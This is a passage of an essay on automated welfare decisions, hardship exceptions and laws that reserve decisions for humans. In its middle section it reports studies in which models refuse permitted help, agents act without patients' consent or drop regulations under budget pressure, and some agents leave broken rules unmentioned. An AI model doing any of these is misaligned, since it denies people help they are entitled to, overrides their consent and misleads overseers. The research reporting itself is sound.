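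Posner and Saran do not assume that the model was the better judge. Some legal scholars think that judges improve the law and maintain public trust in it by departing from rules that produce bad results. But judges who are willing to depart from rules can also reward irrelevant qualities. A benefits official who responded to remorse as these judges did might let Ana keep her payment if she apologised and stop it if she was rude.

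### Rules that harm someone

In the crash case, neither answer was obviously unjust. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested newer models, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, on rules that were hard to defend. Each of the 1,290 cases was a message from an invented person who wanted help getting round a rule. Some cases used reasonable rules for comparison. In the rest, the rule was unjust, came from someone with no right to impose it or was applied unfairly, or the person had a compelling reason to break a sound rule.

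The models declined to help with 75.4 percent of the requests in which there was a good reason to break the rule. In 57.5 percent of cases they discussed what was wrong with applying the rule, but this did not lead them to help.

A refusal here is less worrying than it sounds. The researchers deliberately excluded people who wanted help with a complaint or an appeal, and a model might have given that help willingly. Helping someone evade a rule is also different from granting an exception on behalf of the agency that made it. A cautious official might refuse to help Ana hide her missed appointments and still use a lawful power to spare her. The experiment is better evidence that a model can describe an injustice accurately without that description changing what it does.

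Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, studied how thinking before acting affects what a model does. In most of the study's scenarios, following the rule was also the way to avoid harm. In those scenarios, thinking about what was at stake made two small models, OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1, less likely to do something they had elsewhere judged wrong.

In a separate set of 264 scenarios, the model had to get approval before acting, but waiting for it would let someone who was not present suffer a loss. The model could follow the procedure and let the loss happen, openly break the procedure to prevent the loss while gaining nothing for itself, or contact the person who gave approvals, which followed the rule but came too late to help.

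Reblitz-Richardson compared models that reasoned about the stakes with the same models restating the situation at similar length without judging it. Reasoning made OLMo-3 about 8 percentage points less likely to prevent the loss, about 12 points more likely to follow the procedure, and less likely to contact the approver. With reasoning, Llama-3.1 became 5 points less likely to prevent the loss and more likely to contact the approver, but no more likely to follow the harmful procedure. It still usually broke the rule.

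A third model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, changed more. It chose to prevent the loss in 54 percent of the scenarios when it had to answer immediately, and in 25 percent after reasoning.

More reasoning therefore made the models more careful about following the written rule, which protects people only if the rule does. An agency that relied on step-by-step reasoning to catch exceptions could catch fewer of them. Llama-3.1's response, contacting the approver, is the most promising for social services. It was useless in these scenarios by design, but an agency could make sure that a supervisor answers before a payment stops.

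All three models are small, and larger ones may behave differently. Other language models wrote the scenarios, and the author was the only person who reviewed any of them. The scenarios also made breaking the rule unusually attractive. The model could do it openly, with no downside for itself, and it was certain to work, which real caseworkers can rarely count on.

Tests of larger models do not fill this gap. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law perfectly, but in a case where doing so hurt nobody unfairly. The models in the *Blind Refusal* study advised people who wanted to break a rule rather than deciding their cases. Neither experiment gave a model an official's power to grant an exception. All of these models also predate the strongest ones available in December 2026.

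### Agents that skip the rules

Evidence from AI agents suggests that agencies cannot trust language models to follow procedures that protect people, so the problem is not simply that models are too obedient.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests AI agents on 47 simulated cases built from the records of real patient advocates, who help patients get care that a clinician has recommended. In one case, a patient on both Medicare and Medicaid needs a new walker. The agent has to find out which programme pays, get a prescription and order the walker from a supplier. It must also get the patient's permission before acting, and check facts with someone who can confirm them. Software checks each action as the agent takes it.

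Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, attempted every case three times. They achieved everything the patient needed in 921 of 1,974 attempts. In 254 of those successes, or 28 percent, the agent broke at least one rule. The most common fault was acting without a necessary permission, usually the patient's consent. Claude Opus 5 succeeded most often, in 82 percent of attempts, but broke a rule in more than a third of its successes.

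These agents were not making thoughtful exceptions. A woman may have a good reason to keep her records from a particular clinic, such as a violent ex-husband who works there, and an agent that sends the records without asking can't find that out. Her walker still arrives, so an agency that checks only whether patients got what they needed will count the case as a success.

When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two of the models a correct sequence of steps, the share of attempts that achieved the result without breaking a rule rose from 30 to 91 percent for one and from 44 to 97 percent for the other. This supports written procedure, at least where someone can set out the right steps in advance. Nobody can do that when a case is difficult because no procedure fits it.

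Agents also break rules under pressure. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models choose a toner supplier for an imaginary company. An environmental regulation required a certified supplier, but the cheapest one charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified supplier. Across versions of the task that varied the wording and the penalty, the models' compliance rates ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent.

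Small changes in the instructions had large effects on compliance. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed the regulation when it was a plain command with no mention of a penalty. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it obeyed 34 percent of the time. The fine made breaking the rule a small expense rather than something forbidden. Some agents also broke the rule when a manager with a tight budget asked them to save money. A model might similarly ignore consent requirements if a welfare agency tells it how rarely anyone audits the consent forms.

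A plausible explanation for the contrast with the flour and torn shirt cases is that models tend to pursue whatever goal stands out in their instructions. In the exceptions experiment, the policy was the only instruction the model had. In the simulated cases, the agent also had a task to finish or money to save, and the rule was an obstacle to doing so. By contrast, an official with good judgement who understood both rules would readily spend a cent more than the friend's limit on flour, but would not send a patient's records anywhere without asking.

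### Teaching a model the reasons behind rules

One proposal for getting closer to that pattern is to teach models why a rule exists. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, publish long documents about how their models should behave, and both documents give reasons for many of their rules.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, generally favours good judgement over fixed rules. Its reasoning resembles Schauer's. Rules make behaviour more predictable and violations easier to identify, and it is harder to talk a model out of following them, but they can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. The constitution therefore includes a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping anyone build weapons that could kill large numbers of people, and otherwise relies mostly on explaining its reasons.

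It also argues that training a model to follow a narrow rule may teach it a broader lesson than the developer intended. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever someone mentions their feelings, even when this doesn't help the person, may learn that protecting itself matters more than helping. If this is right, training a model to apply one harsh benefits rule without explanation could affect how it treats claimants in general.

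OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, gives more weight to who issued an instruction. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the organisation using the model, then those of the person talking to it. The model should consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its literal meaning. But the 2025 versions do not let it pursue its own idea of the public good. It may consider what benefits humanity when interpreting the document, but should not act directly for that purpose unless asked.

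Both documents leave an agency largely in control. Under the constitution, Claude should usually follow a restrictive instruction if a legitimate organisation could plausibly have a good reason for it, even an unstated one. A benefits office's instruction to make no exceptions would probably meet that test. Claude should still tell Ana what it cannot help her with, so that she can look for help elsewhere, but doing so would not continue her payment.

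Knowing a rule's purpose helps with only some exceptions. If a claimant misses an appointment because she is at a job interview, a model that knows the appointments exist to get people into work can see that a penalty would make no sense. Ana's refuge is unrelated to that purpose. To spare her the penalty, the model would have to give weight to a family's safety, which the attendance rule does not mention, and have the authority to act on that concern. The agency could make this possible by explaining what else it cares about and what the model may decide on its own.

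The best evidence for teaching reasons is GPT-4o's improvement after it had seen 50 explanations. A published document is not evidence that a model behaves as described. Pattison and colleagues tested models including Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4 after Anthropic and OpenAI had published these documents. The refusal rate across all the models was still about three in four, though it may have differed between developers.

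### Unpredictable answers and unreliable reasons

If an agency gave a model the authority to grant exceptions, claimants and officials would need to know roughly what it would do. But current models' answers can change greatly in response to wording that should make no difference.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine leading models on three dilemmas. In one, an agent monitoring a chemical plant detects a leak but has been instructed to wait for a legal review. The researchers wrote five versions of each dilemma, with the same facts and figures in different words. They also varied how much was at stake, from a contained leak to one that could poison a nature reserve and reach a school. At the same level of danger, rewording alone could change how often a model took a particular action by up to 99 percentage points. None of the nine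 models behaved consistently across all three dilemmas.

Two caseworkers will rarely describe the same family in identical words. If one writes "fled to a refuge" and the other "currently in temporary accommodation", a model could penalise the family under one description but not the other. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) also found contradictions in up to 78 percent of comparisons in some scenarios, even when they asked a model to stick to one school of ethics. This evidence is weaker because they used small models and their questions differed slightly in substance as well as wording.

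People are inconsistent too, as the 61 judges and the child protection investigators in Illinois showed, so a model's consistency should be compared with that of the officials it would replace. GPT-5 was clearly more consistent on a question with a definite legal answer, but nobody has shown that it would be on dilemmas without one, which include most hard cases in social services.

When an official makes an exception, a supervisor or a court can ask why. A model can also give a reason, but that reason may have little to do with what caused the decision. GPT-4o refused the flour both when told to reason about consequences and when told to reason about good character. It wrote a suitable justification each time, which suggests that it was fitting the theory to an answer it would have given anyway. Written reasons still have some value. Okamoto and colleagues found that the agent mentioned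 the rule it was breaking in 96 percent of violations, so an auditor who read the records would notice most of them. The other 4 percent would be hard to find, and two of the models that broke the rule least often were the most likely not to mention it when they did.

Blaming the model is also pointless, because it cannot lose its job or apologise. The agency, the company that sold the model or the worker who approved its answer has to take responsibility. The British social workers already take responsibility for drafts, though they disagree about how accurate the drafts are. They would be in a worse position if they had to answer for exceptions as well.

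### Persuasion and repeated mistakes

If a model makes exceptions based on what people write, they have a reason to write whatever gets them one. Some will lie, and claimants can share successful wording online within hours. Okamoto and colleagues found that employees could get agents to drop the environmental rule by citing a deadline, a budget or their own authority. Anthropic's constitution acknowledges that many people work hard to make the model misbehave, using false contexts and clever arguments, and that the model often cannot check who it is talking to.

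The agency could ask for proof, but the claimants with the best reasons may have the least proof. A woman who left home at night with her children may have no police report, while someone less desperate may have a well-organised file and a language model of their own to write the appeal. Human officials have the same difficulty, and the Australian penalty interviews already favoured people who argued well. But an official can phone a women's refuge to check her account, and an AI agent could do so only if the agency allowed it.

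The last objection concerns scale. Suppose 1,000 claimants live in refuges, spread evenly across 50 offices. Each office has a 10 percent chance of misreading the hardship clause and wrongly refusing all 20 of its claimants. On average, 100 people lose their payments. The number will rarely be far above 200, and it is almost impossible for every office to make the same mistake.

Now suppose one model decides all 1,000 cases, also with a 10 percent chance of misreading the clause. The average number of lost payments is still 100, but there is a 90 percent chance that nobody loses a payment and a 10 percent chance that all 1,000 people do. Anthropic's constitution raises the same concern, that consistent mistakes add up because every copy of a model has the same parameters.

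A lawyer who sees 45 offices pay and five refuse will suspect that the five are wrong. If a single model refuses everyone, there is no disagreement to notice, and the refusals may look like a correct reading of the law. In principle, a shared mistake is easier to correct, because the agency has to change only one system and can then reopen every affected case. Robodebt's income averaging was a mistake of this kind, but the government took four years to stop it.

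## Laws that reserve some decisions for human judgement

A single model could misread a hardship clause for every claimant, so an agency can have its officials apply the clause instead. Some countries' laws require this. Others let software decide but give the claimant a right to have a person look at the case, or let a judge consider whether the result is too harsh.

How much any of these laws can help Ana depends on whether the statute behind her penalty says an official "may" or "must" stop her payment after the fifth missed appointment. If it says "may", someone already has the power to spare her, and the risk is that nobody uses it. A thoughtful official bound by "must" could read her whole file and still have to stop the payment.

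### Bans on full automation in Germany and Finland

Germany's general rule on automated decisions is section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, whose current text appears in lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*. An authority may fully automate a decision if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of judgement". In German law, discretion is a choice between outcomes once the conditions for acting are met. A margin of judgement is latitude in deciding whether a condition is met, as when an examiner marks an essay, and courts review such decisions only lightly.

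If the statute says an official "may" stop Ana's payment, section 35a would prevent software from stopping it on its own. If the statute says "must", the legislature could authorise full automation, and the payment would stop as fast as before. Vague wording does not necessarily prevent automation. If the statute excuses absences for an "important reason", German courts will usually treat the meaning of that phrase as a legal question they can decide in full, which leaves the official no margin of judgement.

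Each German state has its own procedure act, and the federal and state acts usually change together, according to recommendations put to the Bundesrat (2026), the chamber that represents the states. A bill in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg copied section 35a and added a duty to consider facts that the automated process would miss.

Section 31a of Social Code Book X, which has applied since 2017, sets a different test for social benefits. It lets an authority fully automate a decision as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. It doesn't require a separate law to permit the automation, and it doesn't exclude decisions that involve discretion. Like the Baden-Württemberg bill, it requires an authority that uses automation to take account of what a person has told it, if the information matters to the case and the automatic process would not have picked it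 up. The federal employment agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit) keeps a copy of the text, titled *SGB X*.

It seems odd to apply the looser test to people who depend on the state for their rent. The law probably does so because benefits offices make huge numbers of routine decisions, and a strict ban would send all of them to an official whenever the statute allowed even a little discretion. Section 31a lets the office automate ordinary cases and pull out the unusual ones, but this requires somebody to notice that a case is unusual.

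If Ana wrote in a comment box that she was living in a refuge, section 31a would require the office to consider it, and she could argue that the comment was a reason to give the case to an official. If she wrote nothing, she would have to rely on sections 20 and 24 of the code. Section 20 requires the authority to investigate the facts itself and consider everything significant to the individual case, including facts in the person's favour, so a caseworker's note about the refuge should count. Section 24 gives her a chance to comment before the authority interferes with her rights, although the authority can skip this when it issues many similar decisions at once.

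The code is weaker on timing, because an office can hold a missed hearing or supply missing reasons later, even while the case is in court. By then, Ana and her children may have left the refuge. Automated decisions need no written reasons unless the circumstances of the case call for them, though Ana could demand reasons within a year.

Finland's rules are in chapter 8 b of its Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect on 1 May 2023, according to Finnish Customs. The patent and registration office, PRH, explains that an authority may automate a matter only if it needs no case-by-case consideration or an official has already assessed the points that do. The same limit applies to bodies outside the civil service that carry out public tasks, such as the pension insurer Varma, which describes adapting to it in *Automated decision-making*.

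At Traficom, Finland's transport and communications agency, staff set the processing rules in advance and nobody checks the individual decision. The Finnish law covers only rule-based automation, as Hirvonen (2023) noted when it was still a bill, so an agency could not use it to let a learned risk score decide a case. Cases that don't meet the conditions go to a person. According to the Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making*, someone who gets an automated refusal can ask for an administrative review, and the agency must make a separate decision setting out the legal grounds for each use of automation. Finnish Customs doesn't use automation for sanctions.

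Finland's wording would have covered Australia's unlawful cancellations more clearly than Germany's. An Australian official had assessed the excuse before the computer cancelled the payment, so under the German wording a government lawyer could have argued that the decision was not "entirely" automatic. That would not have been enough in Finland, where an official must assess every point that needs individual consideration, including, in this case, whether to cancel at all.

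Both bans rely on the agency to read its own statute correctly. DEWR's officials did not think that changing "must" to "may" had created a new discretion. A Finnish agency that made the same mistake would record in good faith that Ana's case needed no individual consideration, and its software would pass every internal check.

### Rigid policies in English law

English courts have a much older doctrine, not specific to computers, against what lawyers call fettering discretion. An authority with discretion may adopt a policy on how to use it, but may not apply the policy so rigidly that it no longer exercises discretion.

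The leading case is *British Oxygen v Board of Trade*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970. The Board could give grants towards new industrial equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for items costing less than £25 each. British Oxygen, which had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, lost its case. Lord Reid accepted that a large authority with many similar applications might develop a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule, provided the authority was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say".

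This is close to the approach that Schauer attributes to American law, in which an official follows the rule but watches for obvious exceptions. The Board had listened to British Oxygen's case and was entitled to reject it. By contrast, Wandsworth council in London had the power to help families with children find housing, but had decided not to use it for families it thought had made themselves homeless on purpose. In 1981 the Court of Appeal held that this was unlawful because the council had ruled out help before considering the individual child.

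A rule-coded system applies a policy automatically. If an English statute said the agency "may" stop a payment, and the program stopped Ana's with no way for news of the refuge to reach an official who could act on it, she would have a strong case. The agency could defend itself by showing that it ran a phone line staffed by officials who could reverse the penalty. She might then lose even if the line was hard to get through to, because a court would have to decide how poor the service could be before the agency no longer counted as willing to listen.

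Proving rigidity is harder when an official formally makes each decision. A claimant challenging a system like Poland's job centre profiling would want to show that clerks almost never changed the computer's answer, and few claimants have those statistics. Language models could make the evidence easier to find, because an instruction to apply the attendance policy without exceptions is close to a written admission of fettering. It is less clear how courts would treat an instruction to weigh anything unusual in the file. The model would have processed what Ana had to say, but judges have not settled whether that means the authority has listened to her.

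The doctrine applies only where the decision-maker has discretion. If the rule said "must", Ana would have to challenge the rule itself, perhaps as irrational. The mothers in *Johnson* won on that argument, but Sharon Pantellerisco lost on it.

### Hardship clauses and proportionality

Where a statute uses "must", a hardship clause helps by letting an official depart from a rule that would otherwise be binding. The Dutch parliament added one to the law on income-related benefits in 2020, after the childcare benefit scandal. It allows relief from "unfairness of an overriding nature", a formula found in many Dutch statutes. Since January 2026, changes to the Participation Act, the social assistance law, have also given municipalities more room to adapt the act's obligations to a person's circumstances.

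The Dutch General Administrative Law Act already prohibited decisions whose harm was disproportionate to their purpose, but judges had applied this rule timidly. In February 2022, the Council of State set out a fuller test in a case about a mayor in Harderwijk who had closed a home over drugs. Depending on the case, a court may ask whether the measure is suitable for its purpose, whether a milder one would have worked, and whether the outcome is fair to the person.

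Stopping Ana's payment might well encourage people to attend appointments, so it could count as suitable. A smaller deduction would probably do the same, so it is hard to call a full stop necessary. It would also be very harsh for a family to lose its place in a refuge over one more missed meeting. An official who applied the test honestly would struggle to justify the penalty.

Courts have less room to depart from a penalty if an Act of Parliament itself fixes it. The Dutch constitution does not let judges review Acts for constitutionality, and they generally cannot set one aside as disproportionate. In March 2023 the Council of State confirmed a narrow exception. A court may decline to apply an Act in a particular case if special circumstances that the legislature did not take into account would make applying it clash with basic legal principles. This is close to Aristotle's account of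 equity. Ana's case would therefore depend on the parliamentary record. She has an argument if the legislature never considered refuges, but a much weaker one if a member raised them in debate and the majority went ahead anyway, even though she needs the refuge just as badly.

In November 2019, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down most penalties that cut the basic unemployment benefit by more than 30 percent. It accepted 30 percent cuts only if officials could waive them in cases of exceptional hardship. German legislators therefore can't make these penalties mandatory in every case.

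Hardship clauses have two weaknesses that software makes worse. Somebody has to raise the hardship, and a woman who does not want to discuss violence with a stranger may never do so. Officials also tend to read the word "exceptional" as an instruction to refuse. Separately, a legislature may pass a harsher rule than it otherwise would because it trusts the clause to protect the people the rule would harm. If an office grants the same exception every month, it is better to change the rule, as the British government eventually did for people with two paydays in one assessment period.

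A hardship clause can also conflict with a ban on automation. Under section 35a, giving officials discretion to relieve hardship could prevent software from making any decision under that rule, including thousands where nobody is in difficulty. This is the best argument for the looser test in section 31a. A legislature that wants both quick payments and a hardship clause needs a way to automate ordinary cases and leave unusual ones to officials.

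### Rights against solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as losing a benefit does. The article covers simple if-then programs as well as learned models, so it would apply to the software that stops Ana's payment.

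The prohibition on automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR has wide exceptions. Automation is allowed if a contract needs it, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Benefits agencies rely mainly on authorisation by law. Finnish Customs, for example, describes Finland's 2023 legislation as permitting automated decisions despite the GDPR's prohibition. For Ana, then, Article 22 mostly guarantees that a law with some safeguards authorises the program. The express right to have a person intervene applies under the contract and consent exceptions. When national law authorises the automation, that law determines the safeguards.

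European data protection authorities have long advised that an agency cannot avoid the article by having a clerk approve whatever the computer proposes. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the oversight must be more than a "token gesture".

The EU's Court of Justice closed a related gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a poor score for a woman, and the bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have had to answer for the automated part, because the bank did not have the details of how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA had not refused anybody a loan.

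Two weeks later Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied this reasoning to a program that estimated unemployed people's chances of finding work and sorted them into groups. The employment service said its advisers made the final decision. The court held that this did not settle the matter, and sent the case back for a closer look at how far the program's result determined what advisers did. Evidence about how often workers override a system therefore matters in law. A system whose scores workers often reject, as in Douglas County, would be easier to defend legally than Poland's profiles, whatever the two agencies wrote in their manuals.

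Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When assessing whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what qualifies.

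The old article prohibited significant automated decisions unless an exception applied. The new articles generally allow them, with a stricter rule for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

Ana's case might fall under the stricter rule if the program checked her medical history for a valid excuse. Otherwise, the agency could stop her payment automatically and tell her how to object. The safeguards do not require it to keep paying her while a person reviews her objection. Under a rule that says "must", that person could listen carefully, agree that the result was awful and still confirm it, and this would meet the Act's requirement for human intervention.

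The British approach of reviewing only contested decisions is defensible. Most automated decisions are routine and many are favourable, and a person who gets the right payment overnight loses nothing if no official reads the form. The approach also puts scarce staff where there is known disagreement. But it works badly for people who don't contest decisions, and the Robodebt pilots, in which most people never made contact, suggest that there can be many of them.

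### Duties on agencies in the EU and Australia

The EU's AI Act places duties on those who build and use AI systems, and these duties apply whether or not a claimant complains. The Act classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

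These conditions are better than only requiring a human in the loop, and Polish clerks would have benefited from them. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for benefit systems. Authorities that use older systems have until August 2030.

The Act would not help Ana if a rule-coded system stopped her payment. Its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, such as those behind the Australian cancellations and Robodebt's averaging. A language model that assessed her file and recommended a penalty would probably be high-risk. One that only tidied her caseworker's notes might not be, even though a note that omitted the refuge could decide her case, because the Act exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks unless the system profiles people.

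Australia still has only a proposal for a general framework. After the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended one, the Attorney-General's Department consulted in late 2024 on rules for federal agencies' use of automation. The options included assessing a system's effects before it starts, publishing where agencies use automation, telling people when it has affected them, and giving them reasons and a way to seek review. The proposal is broader than the AI Act in one useful respect, because it covers simple programs as well as those built with machine learning.

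Australian social security law already allows computer programs to make any decision that an official may make. The 964 cancellations were still unlawful, because the law required somebody to use the discretion. The software was lawful until the Act changed, so a check before launch would have missed the problem. Agencies would have to compare the program with the Act again after each amendment. Such a check would help Ana more than a right of review, because it would protect her without her having to do anything.

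### England's guidance for social care

England has chosen to issue guidance on AI in social care rather than legislate. On 20 November 2026 the government published its first guidance covering both children's and adults' services, the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026). It is described there as non-statutory and aimed mainly at local authorities, with a separate quick guide for practitioners. Earlier that year, Islington Council's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in adult social care* told staff that no statutory guidance existed, which is still true.

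The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) says that practitioners are expected to keep exercising professional judgement and oversight when they use AI. Its other principles concern governance, accountability and data protection. In it, Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children's services, says that organisations "must take responsibility" for governing AI and supporting its use. That is a welcome correction for the social workers who told the Ada Lovelace Institute that they took full responsibility for their tools. Scotland places more responsibility on individual workers. *Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026), from the Scottish social care regulator, the SSSC, tells workers that they, and not the AI, are responsible for their decisions, and that they must get consent from the people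 they support and never use AI as their only source.

The Department of Health and Social Care gives English care providers more specific advice. Its *Using AI in adult social care*, published in September 2026, warns that there is little evidence that generative AI can write truly personalised care plans, and requires a member of staff to check the accuracy of any plan it helps to write. Accuracy is a low standard, since the draft note that put Ana's absence down to transport and left out the refuge would meet it.

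The government's main argument for AI here is that it saves time. In a pilot in Swindon, an AI tool cut the time needed to write up an assessment from 4 hours to 1.5, and the average assessment conversation from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes. The government presents both as gains. The faster write-up clearly is one, and the shorter conversation may be too, if the lost hour was spent on typing and repeated questions. But people often mention the most important thing late, once they have begun to trust the person asking, and a shorter conversation gives them less time to build that trust.

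In a discussion reported in Social Work England's *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice*, some in the profession said that AI should play no part in decisions about someone's care and that regulation should make this explicit. Such a rule would be difficult to apply, because an AI-drafted case note plays a part in every decision that relies on it. SCIE's *Emerging AI Issues and Trends in Adult Social Care Insights Report* (2026), which the government funded to inform future guidance, reports that suppliers and councils also had doubts about consent, people's capacity to give it, and what AI tools infer about them.

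The guidance could help Ana if she had a council social worker, because it would give the worker official backing to rewrite a thin draft to include the refuge. It does not apply to the benefits office that stops her payment.

### Does individual justice need a person?

All of these laws assume that human judgement adds something. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, defends this assumption in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022). He starts from individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits rather than by generalising from other cases. He argues that an algorithm cannot do this because it works by generalising. A rule-coded system applies categories fixed in advance, and a learned model treats a person like the past cases she most resembles. More data makes the categories finer, but the system still judges her as a member of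 a category.

A person can notice that a fact matters even if no rule or past case identified it. The official in Ana's case can see why this family should keep its payment without having met a family in a refuge before. Binns argues that if the state owes people individual justice, a human has to be involved in some decisions even when an algorithm would make fewer mistakes on average.

One objection to Binns's argument is that people generalise too. An official who spares Ana is presumably relying on general beliefs about what happens to families without a home, and Schauer would add that an official who claims to see each case afresh may be following a stereotype. The argument still holds in a weaker form, because officials can drop a generalisation or switch to another in the middle of a case, whereas a rule-coded system cannot. The contrast is less sharp with language models, which can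 respond to a fact that nobody put on a list. But their answers can also change with the wording of a file, so it would be an overstatement to say that they already judge cases on their merits.

A more practical reply, in line with Green's worry about false reassurance, is that the human review the law requires can be a formality. Binns's argument supports human judgement, so it does not justify review by a clerk who only signs the computer's proposal or who lacks the time, information or power to change the result. If anything, it gives courts a reason to examine what the reviewer knew, could do and actually considered, roughly as the Austrian court did.

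Binns also recognises that individual justice can conflict with consistency. If one official spares Ana and another stops the payment of a woman in the next room of the refuge, the second woman has a grievance she would not have had against a program. No agency can give every file an official's full attention, so it has to choose which files get it. If software makes that choice, a person's access to human judgement depends on a generalisation. An official could judge Ana's case on its merits only if the system had first picked it out.

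## Designing systems that recognise exceptional cases

The simplest way to choose which cases go to an official is by the result the software is about to produce. The software can approve claims in full, while an official decides every refusal, cut or penalty. An agency can adopt this rule without predicting which circumstances will matter. Under it, Ana's fifth missed appointment would send her file to an official instead of stopping her payment.

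### Automatic approvals and human refusals

Software has decided some applications for Sweden's parental benefit since January 2014. It checks the parent's insurance status and income, the right to benefit for that child, and whether another benefit already covers the same days. If everything is in order, it approves the payment. It never refuses an application, even in part, so staff handle the rest. Riksrevisionen's *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), a report by Sweden's national audit office, found that software alone decided 56 percent of 3.3 million cases in 2019. Those decisions took 3.1 days on average, against 8.3 days for all cases, which implies about 15 days for the cases that staff handled.

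GovLawTech's *Decision Ready Processing* describes software at Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs that similarly compares a veteran's claim with medical and service records, then either approves the claim or forwards it to an official with a recommendation. The rules cover 40 conditions, which account for about 77 percent of initial claims. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Issues raised in evidence*, the department told a parliamentary committee that it did not intend to let computers make decisions about collecting debts and would consider each person's circumstances first.

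The Swedish city of Trelleborg lets software refuse people as well. AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden's cities embrace automation of welfare* says that residents meet a caseworker when they first apply for financial aid, then reapply every month, and that a program approves or refuses those who reapply online. Handling times fell from 10 days to 1, according to OECD OPSI, which collects examples of public sector innovation. The Eticas Foundation reports that the city cut its caseworkers from 11 to 3 and did not tell applicants about the automation. The first meeting is a useful safeguard, but the caseworker cannot learn there about a crisis that begins four months later.

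Approving claims automatically means paying some people who do not qualify. When the Swedish agency checked 1,000 random parental benefit cases in 2016, it found errors in 10 percent of them, affecting 2 percent of the days it had paid for. Not all of these were honest mistakes. Riksrevisionen criticised the agency for still having no permanent random or risk-based checks six years after automating the benefit.

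People with complicated cases can also end up in a much slower queue. Försäkringskassan's *En verksamhet och en ekonomi i balans* (2026) reports that 11 of 20 benefits and case types had excessive delays or backlogs in January 2026. These included requests for review and several disability benefits, but not parental benefit or child benefit, where software has been making more of the decisions.

An agency that adopts this design has to define "refusal" broadly. If the rule covers only formal refusals, software can still suspend a benefit, or let it lapse because nobody answered a letter, and either does the same damage as a formal refusal.

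### A pause before the harm

An official who receives a proposed penalty can still approve it in seconds. An agency can make this harder by continuing the claimant's payments until the official has recorded what the penalty would do to the claimant and why it is justified anyway.

Finland has tried part of this design. In *Challenges for individual assessment in digitalised welfare administration*, Tuomola and Saikkonen examined the instructions on social assistance that Kela, the national benefits agency, gives its officials. Social assistance is the benefit of last resort, and Kela can cut it when someone refuses work or training. Until February 2026, the law allowed cuts of up to 20 percent the first time and 40 percent for repeated refusals, but only if the person could still live with dignity and the cut was not otherwise unreasonable. Under a reform that Kela implemented in August 2023,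 officials had to consult social services before imposing a 40 percent cut.

The reform does not seem to have made officials more reluctant to impose cuts. Cuts have become more common since 2023, and Kela still applies them at fixed percentages. The social worker's opinion did not bind Kela, and the new instructions made it harder to learn about a person's life in other ways, because people could no longer explain themselves by phone, only in writing. The new instructions also left out the earlier list of vulnerable groups and the guidance on smaller cuts. Tuomola and Saikkonen studied documents, not individual decisions, so the consultations may have spared some people, and the increase may have had other causes.

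Under a stricter pause, if the social worker objected, the cut could not take effect until a more senior official had answered the objection. Officials would also have to answer specific questions, such as whether the person would lose their home. They can paste in the same answer every time, so managers would need to read a sample. The agency also has to decide who pays for the delay. If it later reclaims the benefit it paid during the pause, a claimant who loses will have a debt as well as a penalty.

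### Flags and comment boxes

A flag marks a recorded fact that may call for an exception, such as a hostel address, a note about violence or a sudden fall in wages. It blocks any automatic penalty and puts the fact at the top of the official's screen. The official still decides what to do.

Some flags need only data the agency already has. For example, the British government could have flagged every Universal Credit claimant with two monthly wages in one assessment period. Homelessness and violence are harder to flag because the person must first have told somebody. About a quarter of the people affected by Australia's unlawful cancellations had a recorded vulnerability, so flags based on those records would have missed the rest, including anyone who had not disclosed violence at home.

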